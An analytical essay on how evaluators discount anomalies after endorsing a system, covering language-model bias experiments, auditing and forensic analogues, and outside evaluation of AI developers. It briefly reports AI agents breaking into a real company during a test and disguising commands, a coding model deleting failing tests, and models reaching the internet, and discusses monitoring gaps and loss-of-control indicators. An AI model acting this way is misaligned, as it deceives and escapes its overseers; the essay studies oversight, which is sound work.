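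The model gained too much confidence from seeing its own answer and lost too much when it heard contrary advice. When both happened, these errors largely cancelled out, leaving it about 9 points too confident. When its answer was hidden, only the second error remained, and its confidence ended up 30 points too low. Once Kumaran and colleagues had allowed for the boost from seeing its own answer, contrary advice still moved the model's confidence about twice as far as Bayes' rule would have, so the 9 points of overconfidence don't show that it discounted the disagreement.

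Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying its first answer. They gave it an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so its final choice still depended on the question.

They also told the model that the first answer had come from another model. It then changed that answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so it no longer tended to stick to a visible answer. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who had written a patch barely affected a model's ratings, but those labels were on patches in a user's message, where the model was already strict. A label may therefore be able to remove the bias but not create it.

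### Staw's task with a language model

In Staw's original experiment, students gave more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave the same task to OpenAI's o4-mini, running each of the four versions 500 times. The table shows how much of the second investment of $20 million went to the division that had received the first.

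| Result of the first investment | The model had chosen the division | A predecessor had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

After bad results, the model cut back sharply regardless of who had made the first choice, and slightly more when it had made the choice itself. The students in Staw's study showed the reverse pattern. The model's behavior is closer to the results of the Polish replication, which found no escalation.

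The difference of about half a million dollars may not come from responsibility for the choice. Barkett and colleagues told the model that made the first choice that senior managers were watching it and that its job depended on sound judgement. They didn't tell the inheriting model this, and the warning alone could have made the first model more cautious. The inherited division was also chosen at random, whereas a model that sees the same figures 500 times might choose the same division nearly every time, so the two groups could have been dealing with different failing divisions. Running one prompt 500 times reliably shows how one model responds to that prompt, but it is not like testing 500 different people.

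Barkett and colleagues also had the model advise an executive who had made the first investment without consulting it. The executive proposed investing in the same division again or switching to the other. They report that the model supported escalation in 26% of 2,000 cases, but they never define "support". The figure is also an average over all four combinations of results and proposals, and in half of the cases the executive proposed switching.

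| Result of the first investment | Executive's plan | Reported support |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Invest in the same division | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch | 85.8% |
| Bad | Invest in the same division | 0% |
| Bad | Switch | 12.6% |

If these figures count agreement with the executive, the model usually wanted to abandon a successful division but rarely a failing one. If they count advice to keep funding the original division, the model almost always gave that advice about a successful division when the executive wanted to switch, but almost never when the executive already wanted to keep funding it. Neither reading makes much sense, so the 26% is weak evidence about escalation.

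#### Two models together

Escalation did appear when two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. Copies with equal standing escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%). When one copy was in charge and the other only advised, they escalated in 115 of 249 (46.2%).

The contrast is large, but in all of these runs the model was responsible for the first choice and the result was bad. No pairs inherited the choice, so it is unclear whether vouching for the division contributed to the contrast. Two equal partners might settle on the same division for another reason, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the first message proposes.

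The reported amounts are also inconsistent. The paper gives the consumer division's average share of the money as 0.462 for the unequal pairs and 0.992 for the equal ones, which are identical to the escalation rates. Those two figures would give an overall average of about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487. The escalation rates may have been entered in the wrong column. The counts of escalating pairs are consistent with the paper's main statistical test, but readers can't tell from the reported amounts how much money each kind of pair put into the failing division.

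#### A character with a lot to lose

In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had for more than twenty years championed a division that was now in decline. His stock options depended on the division, his reputation and job were at risk, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's university fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget, and in 97% of runs it gave at least 60%.

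Barkett and colleagues had no control group and compared this result only with an even split. A proper control would be an executive with the same stock options, divorce and fees who had never supported the division. The stock options alone could explain the choice, since they give him a financial reason to keep the division going. The prompt also asked the model to think about his sunk costs, reputation and legacy. Finally, the executive in the prompt had made the original choice, so the model may have been playing him convincingly rather than defending a choice of its own.

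### Sunk costs and famous experiments

Other tests measure only whether money already spent affects a model's decision. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. For each bias, they wrote pairs of management decisions that differed only in the detail meant to trigger it. They found evidence of every bias in at least some of the models. According to *CogBias* (2026), the models recommended continuing failing projects when the description mentioned sunk costs, even when the expected value favoured stopping.

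A more recent test found almost no sunk-cost effect. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, whether to continue various projects. Mentioning an earlier investment changed how often the model chose to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. Bose also cites another 2026 study that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

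The models in the 2024 tests are older, which might explain the difference. But Bose's scenarios also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the right answer obvious. A person who has vouched for a project rarely gets such a clear description of its prospects.

Bose's experiments also raise a doubt about any attempt to repeat a famous study with a model, because models are trained on accounts of these studies and may have learned what the participants did. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When Bose presented this as a routine task, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group. When the prompt named the experiment, it went along 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the right answer before giving the wrong one. Naming the experiment barely changed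 the behavior of two other models.

Naming the study did not produce a sunk-cost effect, so models don't act out every experiment they recognise. But Barkett and colleagues kept much of Staw's case, including his dates of 1967 and 1972, so the model may have recognised it and identified continuing to fund a failing division as the mistake.

### Producing and endorsing

Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient towards their own work. A model endorses a patch it has written only when it records a judgement that the patch is sound. In their main tests, the model's rating was its first recorded judgement, and it learned nothing new about the patch. The leniency was therefore not caused by an earlier endorsement, though it could lead to a bad one.

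Choosing between answers that someone else has written is closer to endorsing. Khullar and colleagues also had models rate the answers to multiple-choice questions, pick one, and rate them all again. The models raised their ratings of the answer they had picked. This effect was weaker and less consistent than the bias in the main tests, and the models saw no evidence against their chosen answer between the two ratings. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the model also picked one of two supplied answers, and then received contrary advice. But it was still answering a question itself, and when the first answer was attributed to another model, it had never approved that answer.

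None of these studies had a model approve another system's work and then receive evidence that the work was faulty, as when a model approves a colleague's patch and later sees it fail a test. If the bias comes from a model recognising its own writing, the model should not favour the patch, but it may still defend the approval it wrote.

Researchers could test this with Kumaran and colleagues' method. A model would review another system's patches, some with planted faults, and write a short approval of those it thought sound. It would then see a failing test for a patch it had approved and estimate the chance that the patch was faulty. The researchers would leave the approval visible in some conversations and remove it from others. The model would have approved the patch in every conversation, so the groups wouldn't differ in their first opinion, whereas the students who promoted a store manager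 differed from the other students in theirs.

Removing the approval would also remove the reasons it gave, which might be good evidence about the patch. A third group should therefore see the same approval with a note that another reviewer had written it. If the model took the failing test less seriously when the approval was presented as its own than when it was credited to another reviewer, that would be an endorsement effect.

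## What makes evaluators take anomalies seriously, and at what cost?

An evaluator can have good reason to withdraw an endorsement even if she thinks the system is probably sound. Suppose p is the probability that it is unsound, L is the loss from keeping an unsound system, and C is the cost of dropping a sound one. She should withdraw when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + L). If the loss is 50 times the cost, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

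If the reviewer had good grounds for starting at odds of 999 to 1, she could reasonably still be 94% confident in the coding model after the three anomalies. But the remaining 6% chance that it is unsound is three times the threshold. Of 100 models like this, about six would be unsound. If C is one unit, keeping all 100 would mean a loss of about 300 units, and dropping them all would mean a loss of 94. Her confidence is reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving the memo in place. With the same stakes, a reviewer who was only 95% confident after her first tests shouldn't have signed.

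Under the rule, 94 of those 100 withdrawals would involve sound models. Anyone who judged the reviewer by results would see mostly false alarms, so a firm that wants her to follow the rule has to judge each withdrawal by what she knew at the time.

The figure of 50 is a judgement. If an unsound model would do only five times as much harm as losing a sound one, the threshold rises to about 17%, and she should keep the model. So a reviewer who wants to protect her memo can weigh every anomaly correctly and still persuade herself that a failure would be minor. It is harder for her to do this if someone else set the ratio before the first anomaly appeared.

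She can often pause the model and test it instead. Suppose a test would settle the question, and the loss from running it, including work lost during the pause, would be a tenth of the loss from dropping a sound model. The test is worth running once the chance of unsoundness exceeds 0.2%. The CIA's offer to get Zhomov out of the Soviet Union was a test of this kind. For hard-to-audit outputs there may be no practical test, in which case she would have to use the 2% rule.

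An evaluator who discounts anomalies will reach any threshold too late, because her estimate of p is too low. Organisations have tried to correct this by changing who judges anomalies or how anomalies are judged.

### Investigators who approved nothing

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft crashes but does not certify aircraft, so its investigators have no approval of their own to defend. A 1974 act of Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA.

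After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the software's fault. It reported that Boeing's tests had not reproduced the several alarms the crews faced at once. The FAA had relied on pilots in much the same way when it let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, but the board did not publish its report until September 2019, six months after the second crash.

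The board can't ground an aircraft, and the FAA can decline its recommendations. The FDA's safety office suggests that separation may achieve little when the separate office can only give advice. The board also relies on manufacturers' engineers for technical help, which could bring back the deference that weakened NASA's reviews. The board investigates every major airline crash in the country, so its effect is hard to measure without similar crashes investigated by the approvers for comparison.

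### Changing the auditor

Company accounts offer more data, because auditors sign them every year and regulators limit how long one auditor can stay. American rules make the partner in charge of a listed company's audit step down after five years. The European Union generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow extensions.

The evidence on long auditor-client relationships conflicts. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client, with no sign that it became more likely after a long relationship. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) found that Australian audit partners were less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail if they had served it for a long time. The second result is what an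 endorsement effect would produce. The first suggests that new auditors miss things because they don't know the business, though companies in trouble may also change auditors more often.

Mandatory rotation removes that last problem, since the company doesn't choose when to change. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that Chinese auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in a new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last year. The departing partner had already approved earlier accounts, so a new reviewer's perspective can't explain the extra corrections in that last year. The partner probably expected the successor to find any remaining errors. If so, the partner had been able to see the errors before, or at least could have looked harder.

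In Italy, where rotation of audit firms is compulsory, Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year, and that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than later on. An AI developer that replaced its reviewers every year would face similar problems and might find few people qualified to take over.

### Hiding who approved it

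After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the case to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In April the Spanish police reported that the prints did not match. The FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield in May. Two weeks later the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, and the FBI withdrew its finding.

This is unusually close to a direct comparison between evaluators who had vouched for a match and fresh ones, because both groups judged the same fingerprint. The comparison isn't exact, since the FBI had worked from a digital copy. The FBI's own checks had failed because the examiners who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion. In some cases, the bureau later introduced blind verification, which keeps that conclusion from the second examiner.

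In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. They gave each examiner a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one couldn't decide, and one still called them a match.

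Five people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that hiding the approver's name isn't enough. If a colleague knows that the reviewer's coding model is under suspicion, he may find fault with it for that reason alone. The firm could mix the model's file with files on other models, some known to be sound, and ask him to judge them all. This takes more of his time, and he may lack useful background. He needs to know, for example, that the logging service was unreliable that week, but not who signed the memo.

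### Comparing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from looking only for support for their preferred explanation. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses and the evidence, then checks how well each piece of evidence in turn fits every hypothesis. She favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour.

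This makes the reviewer ask how likely the missing scan would be if the model were unsound. But the method could mislead her badly in its simplest form, where she marks each item as consistent or inconsistent. All three anomalies have benign explanations, so she would mark each as consistent with a sound model and count no evidence against it, even though together they divide the odds that the model is sound by 64.

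Experiments have given little support to the analysis of competing hypotheses. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that the method reduced bias only among people without professional experience of analysis. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) compared intelligence analysts who used the method with others who didn't. Analysts trained in it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. In related work, Mandel and colleagues found that averaging several analysts' estimates improved accuracy more than the method did. None of these experiments asked analysts to reconsider a source they had vouched for.

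### Deciding in advance what would count

The last step of Heuer's method is to write down which future observations would show that the conclusion is wrong. The reviewer could have said in her memo that she would withdraw it if the model deleted a failing test in more than 1 job in 200. She would then have found it harder to use the excuse that the test was out of date, because she would have allowed for such cases when she chose the figure.

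Intelligence services do something similar when they list the events that would precede an attack and watch for them. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this method to AI systems that might escape their operators' control. They list seven indicators, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without authorisation, and set out warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental loss of control).

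Choosing a level takes a lot of judgement. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 covers three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, or measurable harm. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, which suggests level 1, but they also broke into a real company and disguised some of their commands, which suggests level 4. Someone who saw the attack as an isolated event in ordinary use might choose level 2.

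By February 2026, all seven indicators had appeared somewhere, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. An evaluator who promised to withdraw an endorsement at the first sign of any of them might have no model left to endorse. A useful commitment needs to specify the rate that would trigger withdrawal, such as one concealed action per 10,000 jobs, and someone other than the endorser needs to do the count.

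#### Five dissenting answers

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates why the counting matters. In early 2026 the company tried to show that the model had not reached a dangerous level of ability, in this case the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the case.

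Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer other than "unlikely within three months", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

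Rechecking only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose one person in five changes their answer when asked again, whatever it was. Rechecking only the five dissenters would leave an average of four alarming answers. Rechecking all 16 people would leave about six, because about two of the 11 who were not alarmed would also change their answers.

The survey's wording could also have steered people. Employees were told that their answers would help to rule the higher risk level in or out, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Even an employee who thought there was a 40% chance the model could do the job had to tick "unlikely". METR recommended a bigger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

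METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating such research. METR was probably right, but the survey gave little support for its conclusion.

A developer can also change the threshold. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. Revising a threshold can be sensible when the old one measured the wrong thing. But outsiders will find it hard to tell a correction from an excuse if the company that would have to act when the threshold is crossed can also change it. They could judge better if the company reported the result under both the old and new thresholds.

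### Review by AI models

Asking a model to review work in a new conversation is the easiest form of blind re-evaluation, and it removed much of the leniency Khullar and colleagues found. It doesn't prevent mistakes the model would make about anyone's work. The August *Risk Report* contains Claude's own review of the misalignment risk assessment. An objection from Claude would deserve attention, but its approval is weak evidence, because a sound model and one hiding its aims might both approve.

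Human investigators also depend on models because they can't read all the records. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

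Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for break-ins by its own models. It used AI agents to search for tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, then scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August, while gathering records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

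Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding all four known cases is a weak test, because a method that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time.

The fourth incident came to light because an outsider was going to see the records, much as the Chinese auditors corrected more errors before a successor arrived. However, the incident exposed a failure to look rather than a discounted anomaly.

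### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

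Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have office space, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them.

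Until then, Anthropic could block METR's reviews altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms, working only from the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing from their review. But if a developer can block reviews, favourable ones are more likely to appear, so a reader should give each favourable review less weight.

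OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which it named four evaluators. The table shows what the outside organisations at both companies are doing.

| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assesses risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on biological and chemical weapons | Needs approval to publish |
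| Accenture | Anthropic | Tests models and their safeguards | Anthropic pays it |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misaligned behaviour in the largest training run | First phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Looks for models working covertly against their developer | OpenAI picks the staff it can interview |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and staff it can consult |
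| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studies the internals of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short.

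OpenAI's control over interviews could greatly reduce an evaluator's chance of hearing about an anomaly. Suppose two of 20 employees know of a serious one. If the evaluator picks five employees at random, the chance of including at least one of those two is 45%. If the company picks the five, the chance could be zero, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing from hearing no complaints.

Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The rule keeps rumours out of its reports, but it would probably also keep out vague unease like OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o.

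Earlier visits turned up problems that insiders had missed. Between July and August, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not say what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not checked its repairs.

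#### Who pays

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consultancy, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

A field experiment supports Anthropic's second thought. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported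 far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the funding may not explain the whole effect. The old auditors also probably knew their figures were false, so the changes address dishonest reporting more than discounting. They would help less with an evaluator who sincerely believes an anomaly has a benign explanation.

### When the outsider has signed

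An outside evaluator who publishes a report agreeing that a model is safe enough has also vouched for it. If the model later misbehaves, people may question the evaluator's judgement as well as the developer's. According to its website, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In both of its reviews on automated research, it agreed that the risk was low or very low.

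The second of these, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that METR was still willing to disagree with Anthropic after agreeing with it earlier. Anthropic had given METR extensive private data. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' fuller investigation and went further, saying that a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in AI research seemed to have been crossed.

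According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, but it estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. By reporting this result, the team at least did not explain it away. But METR could report it without retracting anything, because its earlier review on automated research concerned a weaker model. METR will face a harder test if a model it has judged low-risk causes serious harm.

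Some of METR's habits should make a retraction easier. In the review that discussed Anthropic's survey, it accepted the conclusion but set out its objections to the argument, so it would not have to defend the whole case if new evidence appeared. It also wrote an updated review that dropped two criticisms because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR (2026) advises readers to use the original review, which keeps the faults in Anthropic's first version on record. In March, METR promised a new review if later changes to another Anthropic report materially affected its opinion.

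Outside evaluators could also rotate, but few organisations have the skills, and METR already works with both companies. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. Its earlier work should help it find problems, but it may have formed opinions about the methods. A less demanding safeguard than full rotation would be to give a second team the same files, without the first team's conclusion, and have it judge only the anomalies.

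Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so an auditor that returns for a second year will be judging evidence about a developer it has already passed. A yearly audit may also come too late for any particular model. METR's November review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5.
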